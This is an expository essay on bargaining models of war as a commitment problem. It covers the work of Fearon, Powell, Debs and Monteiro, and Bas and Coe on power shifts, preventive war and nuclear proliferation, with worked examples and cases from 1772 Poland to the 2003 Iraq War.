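Fearon compared this to an old practice in European diplomacy. Schroeder (1975), in *The "Balance of Power" System*, describes the principle of compensation, by which if one state gained territory, the others received similar gains. The best-known case began with Russia's war against Turkey. By the end of 1769 Russian troops had taken Moldavia and Wallachia, close to Austria's eastern border, and the Austrian minister Kaunitz declared that his country could not sit by while Russia destroyed the balance of power. Russia found something to offer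 Austria in Poland, which was in political turmoil. Prussia, Russia and Austria divided Poland–Lithuania in three stages between 1772 and 1795 (Schvéd 2021, *The First Partition of Poland and the Issue of the European Balance*).

Compensation may have kept these three powers from fighting each other in 1772, but the land they received was Poland's. In the model, the rising state gives up something of its own to reassure its rival. In 1772 it reassured its rival with Polish land instead, which is possible only while there is a weak neighbour to divide.

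Fearon suggested this solution in a few paragraphs but did not prove that it would work. Chadefaux (2011) did so in *Bargaining over power*. In his model, two states also bargain in two periods, but each offer divides both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. He showed that the states never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. He concluded that a power shift alone cannot explain war, because something must also stop the states from bargaining over power itself.

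Chadefaux gives several examples of rising states limiting their own strength. In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister Choiseul kept his rebuilt navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken the Royal Navy, but it scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. In 1951 France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries, on which any rearmament would depend, under a common authority. The authority had no troops to enforce its decisions, but it could impose fines and would notice early if either country broke the rules.

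These cases show that states bargain over the sources of power, but they are weaker evidence that the bargains prevented wars. Relations between Britain and the United States were tense in the 1920s, but war between them was never likely, and both also had good reason to sign to save money. Chadefaux argues that the visible cases understate how common the practice is, since states often hold back quietly to avoid alarming others. That is plausible but hard to check, because a state that holds back out of fear looks much like one that never wanted to expand.

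The proof also depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real states. In the basic version, resources are useful only for war, so a state loses nothing in peacetime by giving them up. But economic strength is useful in peacetime too, and Chadefaux notes that China might not be willing to slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. The basic version also has only two periods, so the rising state has no time to rebuild what it gave up. In practice, scrapping warships only delays the problem if the state keeps its growing shipyards.

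Some kinds of strength are hard to hand over in the right amount. A state cannot give back military skill or technical knowledge once it has learned them. Chadefaux replies that they mostly multiply the value of troops and equipment, so a state can offset them by giving up more of those. His reply works less well for a weapon that changes the odds of winning by itself. A state's first nuclear bomb cannot be divided, so the state may have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable side. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) had found a similar limit when two sides bargain over territory that is a source of power. The two sides avoid war if a small transfer of territory changes the odds only slightly, but may fight if it changes them sharply.

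Chadefaux showed that this peaceful result also requires the two states to be equally patient. A rising state that cares little about the future may refuse to give up enough today to satisfy a declining state that cares about it a great deal.

Other countries and domestic politics can also make reassurance difficult. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and may lose more that way than it would in a war with the first. Such concessions can also endanger leaders personally. When the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi accepted new naval limits in 1930, many on the right and in the army regarded it as treason, and he was the target of an assassination attempt the same year. His successors could also abandon the limits, so even a sincere leader could guarantee them only for a time.

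### Preventive motives and other causes

Anarchy is constant in world politics, so it cannot explain why only some rivals fight. Fearon accepted this objection but answered that the model also includes factors that vary, mainly the size of the power shift and the cost of war relative to the stakes.

Fearon was cautious about how many wars this commitment problem explains. He argued that in 1914 a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. This could explain why leaders showed a lack of interest in a settlement, which astonished Trachtenberg, though they would also have been silent if they had never thought of a bargain. Fearon suspected that, as in 1914, preventive fears usually contribute to a war alongside other causes, such as private information. He cited the political scientist Jack Levy, who had also concluded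 that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own.

Fearon left to later research how preventive fears and private information combine, but the example suggests how they might. When p₂ is 0.34, the states can settle peacefully, but only if the rising state demands no more than 0.04 in the first period. If the declining state wrongly expects p₂ to reach 0.36, it will value accepting at no more than 5.86 and will fight instead, because it values fighting at 6. A shift slightly too small to cause a war between perfectly informed states can therefore cause one if the declining state overestimates it by two percentage points.

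## When a power shift is too large for peace (2006)

For about ten years after Fearon's article, political scientists who built formal models of war worked mostly on private information. Robert Powell did some of that work. By 2006 he thought private information left important wars unexplained, and he wanted a general rule for when a commitment problem makes war certain. Fearon's model could not provide this rule because its results depend on the rising state making every demand.

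### Wars that outlast uncertainty

Powell's doubts began with long wars, which continue after the two sides have learned each other's strength. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell noted that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last more than twenty-five. Fearon had explained these long wars by a commitment problem. A temporarily weak government would like to end the war by offering the rebels regional autonomy, but it will probably recover and take the autonomy back, so the rebels fight while they have the chance.

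Long wars are less common between states. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. The evidence from long wars therefore applies more to civil wars than to wars between great powers, although the few long wars between states were among the most destructive.

For great powers, Powell relied more on Britain's growing certainty about Hitler before it went to war in 1939. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, accepted that this might be the first step in an expansion eastward but warned against jumping to that conclusion. By late August 1939, British officials had much less doubt. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

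Germany's uncertainty about Britain is harder to dismiss as a cause. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it less than four hours later, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Even on the eve of the invasion he expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell thinks that if Hitler had been certain of British resolve that spring, he would probably have put off the crisis over Poland, since he had predicted in 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945. Uncertainty therefore helps explain when the war began, but not why Hitler attacked Britain in 1940, after it had repeatedly refused to come to terms.

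This is good evidence that private information was not the whole cause. It is weaker evidence for a commitment problem, because Britain might have refused to give Hitler a free hand in the East even if he could have committed to stopping there. Powell admitted that no theorem had ruled out private information as a cause of long conflicts, and he called the move towards commitment problems a research "bet".

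### Powell's condition

The general rule first appeared in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004), which compared models of coups, civil wars, party politics and preventive war. In each model, two sides divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure a share of the stream, but force destroys part of it. Powell found that bargaining failed for the same reason in every model, and he proved that it must fail whenever power shifts far enough in one period. His 2006 article, *War as a Commitment Problem*, applied the result to war between states.

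The proof starts from what each side can secure by force, which is the amount it can guarantee itself on average, whatever its rival does. Let R₁ and R₂ be what the rising state can secure before and after the shift, D₁ what the declining state can secure before the shift, and V the total value of everything to be divided, now and in the future.

The declining state will keep the peace only if it expects at least D₁ from doing so. In the next period, the rising state will be able to secure R₂, so it will not honour any deal that leaves it with less. Seen from today, that claim is worth δR₂. Even if the rising state takes nothing at all in the first period, the declining state can therefore get no more than V − δR₂ from peace. It attacks if D₁ is larger than this. Rearranged, the condition for war is

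δR₂ − R₁ > V − (R₁ + D₁).

The left side is the growth in what the rising state can secure by force from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus that peace saves, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting now. If the growth is larger than the surplus, no peaceful path can satisfy both states. The proof does not depend on who makes the offers or in what order.

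In the example for Fearon's model, the good is worth 10 in total, δ is 0.9, each side loses 1 by fighting, and the rising state begins with a 0.3 chance of winning. War in the first period is worth 2 to the rising state and 6 to the declining state, so the surplus from peace is 2.

If the rising state's chance of winning grows to 0.6, war will be worth 5 to it in the second period, or 4.5 seen from the first. The amount it can secure has grown by 2.5, which is more than the surplus, so war is certain. If its chance grows only to 0.5, war will be worth 4 to it in the second period, or 3.6 seen from the first. The amount it can secure has then grown by 1.6, which is less than the surplus, so peace is possible.

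In Fearon's model, war nevertheless occurs in both cases because the rising state keeps the whole surplus. Powell's condition allows for the best case, in which the declining state keeps it. With p₂ at 0.5, the declining state will wait only if it keeps nearly four-fifths of what peace saves after the shift. Such a deal is possible, but a state that has just become weaker may not be able to bargain for it.

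Fearon's threshold is the smallest shift that can cause war if the declining state bargains badly, and Powell's is the smallest that causes war however well it bargains. Between p₂ = 0.344 and p₂ = 0.544, the outcome depends on how the states share the surplus. Doubling the cost of war to 2 for each side raises Powell's threshold from 0.544 to 0.756 but hardly changes Fearon's.

### How destructive a war can be

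The condition becomes simpler if the states are very patient and war destroys a fixed share d of the good, whoever wins. The rising state's chance of winning grows by Δ, and war is certain if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The size of the shift needed rises quickly with the damage from war.

| Share of the value that war destroys (d) | Shift that Δ must exceed | p₂ must exceed, if p₁ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.41 |
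| 20% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 1 | impossible |

If fighting destroys half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power can make war certain, because a state's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 1. Suppose the declining state is sure to win today and sure to lose tomorrow, and war destroys half of what is at stake. The declining state would get the remaining half by fighting today. If it waits, the rising state could get only half by fighting tomorrow, so it should accept half and let its rival keep the rest. The declining state therefore does as well by waiting as by fighting. If the states are less patient, the shift needed to make war certain is even larger, because they care less about losing power later.

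An all-out war between two nuclear powers that could each survive an attack and retaliate would probably destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over. On this reasoning, no shift in power, however large, should by itself force them into such a war. This fits Eisenhower's doubt that victory over the Soviet Union would be worth having.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the declining state can keep some of what peace saves. Suppose war destroys half the good, δ is 0.9, and the rising state's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.6. Fighting at once is worth 3.5 to the declining state. If the rising state kept the whole surplus from peace after the shift, as in Fearon's model, waiting would be worth only 2.8, and the declining state would attack. But because such a destructive war makes the surplus large, the declining state would need to keep only about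 a sixth of it to be willing to wait. That seems much easier to achieve than the four-fifths it needs in the milder example, though the model does not guarantee it.

The ceiling of one half also assumes that war would be equally destructive before and after the shift. If the damage differs, war can be certain only if the shares destroyed by a war before the shift and a war after it add up to less than 1. If a war today would destroy 80 per cent of the good, it could become unavoidable only if a later war would destroy less than 20 per cent, as it might if the rising state gained a technology that could disarm its rival.

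The damage must also matter to the leaders who decide. Those who expect to survive in a bunker, or who would rather see their country ruined than ruled by an enemy, may not count half the value as lost. Because d is the damage leaders expect, they may put it at only 5 or 10 per cent if they believe an attack on a single laboratory or missile base will stay limited, even though both countries have nuclear weapons. A shift of about a tenth would then be too large for peace. The ceiling is therefore more reassuring about a deliberate all-out war than about a limited attack that might grow into one.

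### First strikes

Fearon had treated pre-emptive war and preventive war as separate commitment problems. Powell showed that his condition covers both. Let f be what a state adds to its chance of winning by attacking first. If the rising state wins with probability p + f when it attacks and p − f when its rival does, the advantage of striking first is the difference, 2f. No division removes the temptation to attack for both sides if

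2f(1 − d) > d.

This is the earlier condition with 2f in place of Δ, so the thresholds in the table apply here too. In the gunslinger example, the stronger state won with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if it did not, a difference of 0.3. If war destroys 20 per cent of the value, this difference exceeds the limit of 0.25, so neither state can safely leave the other alone.

The two conditions match because a state that negotiates for another day also gives its rival another day to strike first. While its offer is pending, power shifts to the rival. Neither army has grown, but the effect on what each state can secure is the same as if the rival's had.

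### Territory that brings strength

Some concessions strengthen the state that receives them. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. A government may be willing to give up one such place but fear that its rival will use it to demand another.

Fearon found in 1996 that this fear is not enough to cause war. In his model, one state makes a demand in each round, and each side's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it holds. If the odds change smoothly with territory, the state making the demands can always choose one small enough that its opponent would do no better by fighting. Over repeated rounds, the opponent loses ground step by step but would never gain by fighting. By this reasoning, the Finns' belief in 1939 that Stalin would come back for more does not by itself explain why they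 fought over a few islands.

War can occur if a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass or river crossing, sharply changes the odds of winning. The state that holds the pass may have to choose between fighting with it now and fighting without it later, because no smaller concession is available. In Fearon's version, any jump in the odds, however small, can cause war if the states are patient enough, partly because he gives war a fixed cost that becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits.

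When Powell assumed instead that war destroys a share of those benefits, the answer depended on who makes the demands. Even a small jump is still dangerous if the state gaining territory makes them, but if the state giving it up does, the jump must be at least as large as the thresholds in the table to be dangerous. If war destroys 20 per cent of the value, losing a pass that moves the odds from 0.4 to 0.6 would leave room for a deal, but losing one that moves them to 0.7 would not. Rivers and ridges are common, but few are likely to change the odds of a whole war by 30 percentage points.

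### Rival factions at home

Shifts in power inside a country can have the same effect. For example, two states dispute a good worth 100, war destroys 20 per cent of it, and the stronger state has a 0.6 chance of winning. If each state were internally unified, both would prefer a peaceful division to war as long as the stronger state got between 48 and 68.

Now suppose two factions compete for control of the stronger state. Whichever holds power keeps 80 per cent of what the state has and gives the other 20 per cent to prevent a revolt. In peace, the ruling faction has a 0.5 chance of keeping power, so it can expect half of whatever the state gets. If it fights a war and wins, its chance of keeping power rises to 0.9 and its expected share to 74 per cent. War is worth about 35.5 to the ruling faction, so it will accept a settlement only if the state gets at least 71. The weaker state will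 concede no more than 68, so the two states fight.

Both factions would be better off if the one out of power could commit to sharing the gains from peace once it rules, but it has no way to do so. This is a rational version of the old suspicion that governments start wars to stay in office. This explanation holds only if victory greatly improves the rulers' chance of keeping power. In this example, a deal would still be possible if that chance were 0.8 after victory.

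### Whether real shifts are large enough

Powell conceded that the shift his condition requires looks very large. He also pointed out that governments can respond to a change in resources. A state that falls behind economically can spend more of its income on arms, as Germany could have done before 1914, so a large economic shift need not become a large military one. In his later survey, he left open how much shifting power matters in practice.

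The best statistical evidence he could cite comes from American state politics. In a legislature, a few seats can move a party from full control to almost none, so power can shift suddenly. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo found that parties which expect to lose control soon are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to reverse, even though such rules are inefficient. This supports the general mechanism, but legislatures have fixed rules about what a majority can do, while governments have no similar guide to how much stronger a rival will be next year.

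Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raised a more basic objection in *The Armed Peace*. If a commitment problem causes a war, the war should end when fighting has removed the problem. In Fearon's and Powell's models, fighting removes it only by eliminating one side. Yet 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended before either side had won a total military victory. If two states can make peace while the commitment problem remains, it is not clear why the problem made them fight.

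Leventoğlu and Slantchev built a model in which war is a series of battles. In each round the states can agree on a division, and then each decides whether to fight. Every battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse. A state that attacks while its rival is holding back cannot collapse in that battle, so surprise gives it a large advantage.

This advantage does not always lead to war. A state can deter a surprise attack by threatening to fight on long enough to make the attack unprofitable. But both states would want to settle soon after the first battle, so neither believes the other's threat of a long war. As fighting destroys resources, there is less to gain from continuing, and at certain points the threats become credible enough to support peace. By then both sides may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

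Their result shows that a surprise attack may secure less than one would expect from the odds in the first battle, because the victim can keep fighting. It does not refute Powell's proof, which concerns what a state can secure no matter what its rival does. The objection about how wars end is also weaker for attacks with a narrow aim. If an attack destroys the weapon or factory that was about to change the balance of power, it may remove the commitment problem without eliminating the rival, at least until the rival rebuilds.

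### Slow shifts

Economic growth is an awkward case for the theory because it changes the balance of power slowly. In a 1999 book, Powell had judged that differences in growth were probably too small to cause war in this way, though he warned that realistic numbers are hard to find for such simple models. The condition also depends on the length of a period, the time between one offer and the next. If two governments can renegotiate every month, power hardly shifts between offers, even if one government is overtaking the other within a decade.

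The political scientist Colin Krainin later showed that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough. Comparing the present with a date several periods ahead, instead of with the next period, shows why. Suppose the good is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.99, so the total is 100, and war costs each side 10. The rising state's chance of winning grows by 0.02 a year, from 0.3 to 0.6 over fifteen years. In the first year, what it can secure by force grows by only 1.8, far below the surplus of 20.

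But after fifteen years, war will be worth 50 to the rising state, or 43 discounted to today. Even if the declining state had the whole good until then, it could expect at most 100 − 43 = 57 from peace, which is less than the 60 it can expect from fighting now. Some fighting must therefore occur within the fifteen years, although no single year brings a large change.

This requires governments to care a lot about the distant future. If δ were 0.98, with the cost of war still a tenth of the total value, the same fifteen years of growth would no longer make war certain. Few political leaders behave as if a benefit fifteen years away were worth 86 per cent of one today. Slow shifts could therefore cause war between very patient states, but they are a weaker cause than the sudden shifts in Powell's original condition.

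### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell also described a commitment problem that can arise without a shift in power, when the arms needed to keep the peace are expensive. Suppose two equal states each have half of the world's resources, worth 50 a year, and each spends 10 a year on defence, leaving 40 to consume. If they fight and war permanently destroys 15 per cent of all resources, the winner gets the remaining 85 a year and no longer needs an army. An even chance of 85 is worth 42.5, so patient states would both rather fight. If war would destroy 30 per cent, an even chance of the remaining 70 is worth 35, and they would stay at peace.

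As a rough rule, war becomes attractive to at least one side when it would destroy a smaller share of resources than both sides together spend on deterrence. Mutual disarmament would be better still, giving each state 50 a year, but each would then be exposed if the other secretly rearmed, so this too is a commitment problem. The calculation assumes that the winner no longer needs arms, which is unlikely if other rivals remain.

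Eisenhower considered this problem in September 1953 in a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that the United States would have to be ready at any moment to do the Soviet Union more damage than the Soviets could expect to do in return. He believed this would deter an attack. But if the effort had to go on indefinitely, he feared that its cost would lead to war or to dictatorship at home. Americans would then have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment they could choose.

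The letter is good evidence that a president could see war as an alternative to paying for deterrence forever, but it is not a plan for war. Eisenhower was discussing what would follow if Soviet leaders refused any honest effort at international control of nuclear weapons, and he went on to look for cheaper ways to deter them. His administration relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, partly because they cost less than large armies. American forces still cost roughly $34 billion to $38 billion a year after the Korean War, according to the National Park Service, and aid to allies added nearly $12 billion. The United States kept paying, and as both arsenals grew, the expected damage from a war rose far above the cost of avoiding one.

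## Power shifts that states choose and hide (2003 to 2016)

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising state grows stronger whether or not it wants to. This fits economic growth, an exogenous shift because it comes from outside the dispute. A nuclear weapons programme is an endogenous shift because a government chooses it, and the government can decide against it if it expects a rival to attack before the weapons are ready.

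The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built a theory of war around this decision in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argued that shifts large and fast enough to threaten peace almost always come from military programmes rather than economic growth. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* illustrates this by contrasting Japan and West Germany with Iran. Japan and West Germany gained quickly on the American economy in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military or a nuclear weapon, and the United States never treated them as threats. Iran has not been gaining on the American economy, but a nuclear weapon would make it secure from an American invasion for the first time. Japan and West Germany were also democracies and American allies, so their case does not show how Washington would react to fast growth in a hostile country.

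### How the model works

In the model, the rising state has one chance to arm. It moves first, deciding whether to pay for a weapons programme. The declining state cannot see this decision directly, but gets an imperfect signal of it from spies, satellites or inspectors. The declining state can then attack, which would stop any programme, or offer a division of the disputed good. The weapon takes time to build, so the balance of power changes only in the next period. If there has been no war by then, a rising state that has built the weapon can demand better terms.

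The result depends on this delay. If a government could have a weapon on the day it decided to build one, a rival could not attack in time to prevent it, so the threat of attack would not deter the government.

In the example used for Powell's condition, the good was worth 10, war cost each side 1, and the rising state's chance of winning grew from 0.3 to 0.6. That shift was exogenous, and it made war certain. Suppose instead that the same shift comes from a weapons programme, and that the rival has a perfect signal of whether the rising state has started one. If it has, the rival attacks, and the rising state can expect 2 from the war, minus whatever it has spent. Without a programme, the balance of power stays the same, and any peaceful division gives the rising state between 2 and 4. It therefore does not build. It still could not commit to using the weapon modestly, but the threat of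 attack prevents the shift that would make this a problem.

A weapon that changes the balance less may not be worth a war, in which case the declining state will tolerate it and the rising state can build it openly. American officials reasoned this way in 1964, when they expected a Chinese test but thought it would change too little to justify an attack. In the model, then, a fully visible programme never leads to war, whatever its size, so war requires uncertainty about what the rival is doing as well as a commitment problem.

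Russia's Great Programme is hard to reconcile with this result, because Russia went ahead with it even though Germany could see it and had time to attack. But visibility deters a rising state only if that state also believes its rival would attack. Germany had never clearly threatened to attack if Russia continued, and Russian leaders may have doubted that it would fight Russia and France together.

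The same difficulty affects Kocher's conclusion about China. He thinks the United States could deter China from building a navy able to operate worldwide, because the work would take decades and be easy to see. But a navy grows one ship at a time, and no single ship would be worth a war, so it is hard to say when an American threat of war would become believable.

### Illustration 1: when a secret programme pays

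A state that builds in secret is gambling that its rival will not detect the programme. Suppose the programme costs 1, brings a gain of 10 if it succeeds, and leads to a loss of 20 if the rival detects it and attacks. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the programme is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 on average, so the state should build. At 40 per cent, it is worth −3. The programme is worth building only if the chance of detection is below 30 per cent.

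Inspections can therefore prevent a programme without being very reliable, as long as the rival would attack if it detected one. Even perfect inspections would not deter a programme if the rival would do nothing after detecting it.

### Illustration 2: attacking without evidence

A rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a state has a secret programme. If it sends inspectors who would miss a real programme half the time, and they find nothing, the chance falls to 25 per cent. Among 100 such states, 40 would have a programme, and the inspectors would miss 20 of them. They would also find nothing in the 60 states without a programme, so 20 of the 80 clean reports would be wrong.

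If the rival would lose 10 from a completed weapon, and there is a one-in-four chance that the other state is building one, waiting has an expected loss of 2.5. If the rival would lose only 2 from war, it attacks, even though three times in four there is no weapon to stop. The attack is rational because failing to stop a real weapon is so much worse than fighting an unnecessary war.

If the rival could send the inspectors again and they still found nothing, the probability would fall to 14 per cent and the expected loss to about 1.4, and the rival would then do better to wait. With these numbers, it should attack after the first report only if the weapon might be ready before the second.

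### The effect of a more powerful weapon

The 40 per cent in the second illustration was arbitrary and is inconsistent with the first. A state facing those costs and gains would not build if inspectors could catch it half the time, and a rival who knew this would be less suspicious. In Debs and Monteiro's model, each side's choice must be rational given the other's.

Suppose inspectors would detect a programme only 20 per cent of the time, and an attack lowers the state's payoff by 20 whether or not it has a programme. If the rival never attacked without evidence, the state would always build. Certain attack would stop the state from building, but then the rival would have no reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably. The state builds about 24 per cent of the time, and the rival attacks after 75 per cent of clean reports, with four in five of those attacks hitting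 a state that has no programme.

A more powerful weapon then has two opposite effects on the risk of war. It raises the risk by giving the rival reason to attack on weaker suspicion. But the fear of attack also discourages the state from building, which leaves the rival with less to suspect. If the weapon's gain to the builder and its harm to the rival both double to 20, programmes become rarer but war becomes more common. The state builds only 12 per cent of the time, but the rival attacks after 92 per cent of clean reports, and nine in ten of those attacks are mistaken.

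These frequencies are far too high to describe real governments, which have other ways to respond and rarely choose at random. The share of mistaken attacks follows from a simpler calculation. A rival that loses 10 from a weapon and 2 from a war should attack whenever it puts the chance of a programme above 20 per cent. If it would lose only 1 from a war, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that states which can wage preventive war effectively are more likely to wage it against countries that are not arming.

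### Iraq in 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors dismantled an Iraqi nuclear programme that was more advanced than Western governments had realised. The inspectors left in December 1998. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme and could have a bomb before the end of the decade, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed.

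Inspectors returned that November. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, told the Security Council his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other banned weapons, said his remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

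The Iraq War is Debs and Monteiro's main case. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) summarise the argument that Iraq could not commit to forgoing nuclear weapons and the United States could not establish that Iraq was not developing them. In *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, a record of a 2013 exchange, Debs and Monteiro reject the common view that misperception and irrationality in Washington and Baghdad caused the war, and argue that a strictly rational account is enough to explain it.

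The political scientist David Lake, who had often defended rationalist theories himself, disagreed with Debs and Monteiro. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) argued that private information was not an important obstacle to a settlement and that both governments had deluded themselves. He also argued that domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq afterward had contributed to the war, and that bargaining theory ignored both. In his reply to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he wrote that a rational model is not right just because it predicts the war.

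Lake also asked where the uncertainty was, writing that everyone in the Bush administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. (A reader quotes the passage in the discussion under Kocher's article.) Strong conviction can still fit the model. If a government begins 90 per cent sure and inspectors who miss half of all programmes find nothing, it should still be 82 per cent sure. With the costs in the second illustration, waiting would become the better choice only after six clean reports in a row. But then the initial 90 per cent explains the war, and Lake's account explains where that confidence came from, while the model does not.

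Spaniel, another political scientist, objected that Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. If uncertainty was the problem, Washington had good reason to wait for more information. One possible answer is that Iraq was cooperating only because of a large army on its border that could not stay there indefinitely. Waiting would then have harmed the United States, though perhaps less than the war did.

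The aims of the invasion are also hard to explain. Washington Monthly pointed out that occupying Iraq and making it a democracy had been part of the plan from the start. Uncertainty about where the weapons sites were could explain the occupation, since an attacker may have to occupy a country to find sites it could otherwise destroy from the air, but it does not explain the wish to build a democracy.

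Coe's dissertation, which contains *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, offers a rival explanation based on the cost of arming. This explanation resembles Powell's case in which deterrence costs more than war, and it does not require anyone to be mistaken about weapons.

Any account of the war must also explain why Saddam did not prove that he had no banned weapons. Jelnov and colleagues argue that openness would have weakened him at home, where many in his own ruling circle believed he had such weapons, and in the Arab world. He thought it might encourage Iran or Israel to attack, and he did not expect American ground forces to reach the heart of the country. In Debs and Monteiro's treatment of inspections, the weaker state also worries that the stronger one may want war for another reason, such as control of the weaker state's resources. If so, proving that it has no weapons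 would not protect it.

Jelnov and colleagues built a model in which some governments would rather suffer an attack than open their facilities, and the rival cannot tell which ones. In this model, a state with no bomb may refuse inspection, and its rival may attack even after intelligence has correctly reported that there is no bomb. More accurate intelligence makes the rival less inclined to attack, even after a report that a bomb exists, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to build one, and a report of a bomb is therefore more likely to be false.

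Debs and Monteiro show how a rational government could attack a country that has no weapons programme. The record of 2003 offers more support for their claim that this could happen than for their claim that it did, because the administration seems to have been too sure that Iraq had a programme to weigh the evidence as the model requires.

### When the rival strikes

A state in Debs and Monteiro's model has only one chance to build, so its rival has no reason to watch and wait. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe built models that allow for waiting. In the first, which Bas and Coe (2012) set out in *Arms Diffusion and War*, the new weapon arrives by chance. Let λ be the probability that the rising state gets it in any one period, and measure the costs of war per period, with c for the declining state's cost and C for both sides' together. The declining state attacks if

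λ × δ/(1 − δ) × (Δ − C) > p₁ + c.

The left side is what it can expect to lose by waiting one more period. The right side is what it gains in that period by taking the whole good peacefully instead of fighting for it.

With δ at 0.9, p₁ at 0.3 and p₂ at 0.6, a total war cost of 1 for each side comes to 0.1 per period. The condition becomes 0.9λ > 0.4, so a shift that would cause war if it were certain to come next period is tolerable if its chance of coming is below 44 per cent. For a weapon that raised p₂ to 0.9, the limit would be 11 per cent.

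If λ rises as a programme advances, the declining state does best to delay war until success looks close. The delay gives the rising state a chance to finish early by luck and a reason to hide its progress even after everyone knows that the programme exists.

Bas and Coe apply this to the American atomic monopoly. In June 1946 Truman privately wrote down a plan to stockpile atomic bombs and "drop one on Stalin". He never attacked, and they argue that this was partly because he expected the monopoly to last for years. But Eisenhower had warning of a larger Soviet thermonuclear force in 1954 and did not attack either, so better estimates of Soviet progress probably would not have led Truman to attack.

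The 2012 model also qualifies one of Fearon's findings. His declining state had no later attack to fear, because power shifted in only one direction. If either side might get the weapon first, each may expect a preventive war later, which can give it a reason to fight now, before anyone has the weapon. Bas and Coe suggest that fear of Israel's nuclear programme played a part in the Six-Day War of 1967, though they acknowledge that historians dispute this.

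### Growing suspicion

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe let the rising state decide in every period whether to continue its nuclear programme. The state must master two stages, such as enriching uranium and then building a working bomb. The declining state sometimes gets reliable news of which stage the programme has reached, and otherwise has to estimate it. Without a deal, the rising state always continues, because its rival gives it no reward for stopping.

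Suppose a programme has a 30 per cent chance of passing the first stage each year and a 10 per cent chance of passing the second. After one year without news, the rival should think it 28 per cent likely that the programme has reached the second stage. The estimate rises to 60 per cent after three years and 94 per cent after ten. If the chance of passing the second stage is instead 50 per cent a year, the estimate never rises above 43 per cent, because a programme that had reached that stage would probably have produced a bomb by then.

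*A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, the early version, describes four ways events can unfold when the rival would attack a programme it knew to be in the second stage. The programme may succeed before anyone expects it to, as the Soviet one did in 1949. The rival may discover that the programme has reached the second stage and attack at once, as Israel did against Iraq's reactor in 1981 and Syria's in 2007. The rival may hear nothing for so long that it attacks on suspicion. Or it may learn that the programme is still at an early stage in time to end a crisis, after which suspicion starts to build again. The same two states could follow any of these paths, depending on luck.

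In Bas and Coe's model, attacks on suspicion can be mistaken in a different way from those in Debs and Monteiro's. The programme is real, and the attacker misjudges only its progress. Larger shifts in power bring earlier attacks and more of these mistakes. The model describes the repeated crises over Iraq in the 1990s better than the invasion of 2003, when there was no active nuclear programme to misjudge.

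Better intelligence reduces mistaken wars but does not always stop weapons from spreading. In the online appendix, Bas and Coe give formulas for two extreme cases. Both are applied here to the programme with yearly chances of 30 and 10 per cent of completing its first and second stages, as the rival's yearly chance of getting reliable news rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If the rival never attacks on suspicion alone, the programme's chance of eventually succeeding falls from 53 to 18 per cent, because the rival is more likely to catch it in the second stage. If the rival attacks after a single year without news, the chance of success rises from 3.2 to 4.6 per cent, because reassuring news gives the programme more time.

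Slowing a programme down can also backfire. A rival that expects slow progress waits longer before attacking, and the extra time may more than make up for the builder's lost speed. Outside help can likewise hurt a builder by alarming its rival sooner.

A deal could avoid both war and the weapon, but only if the rival can detect cheating and would attack in response. The early version found that progress can make a deal easier to enforce, because the rival would be willing to attack a state close to a bomb. Progress also gets the state better terms. A government may therefore start a programme as much to trade it away for concessions as to finish it, and the prospect of a better deal later can undermine an agreement that would have stopped the programme at the start.

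## How often power shifts have led to attack

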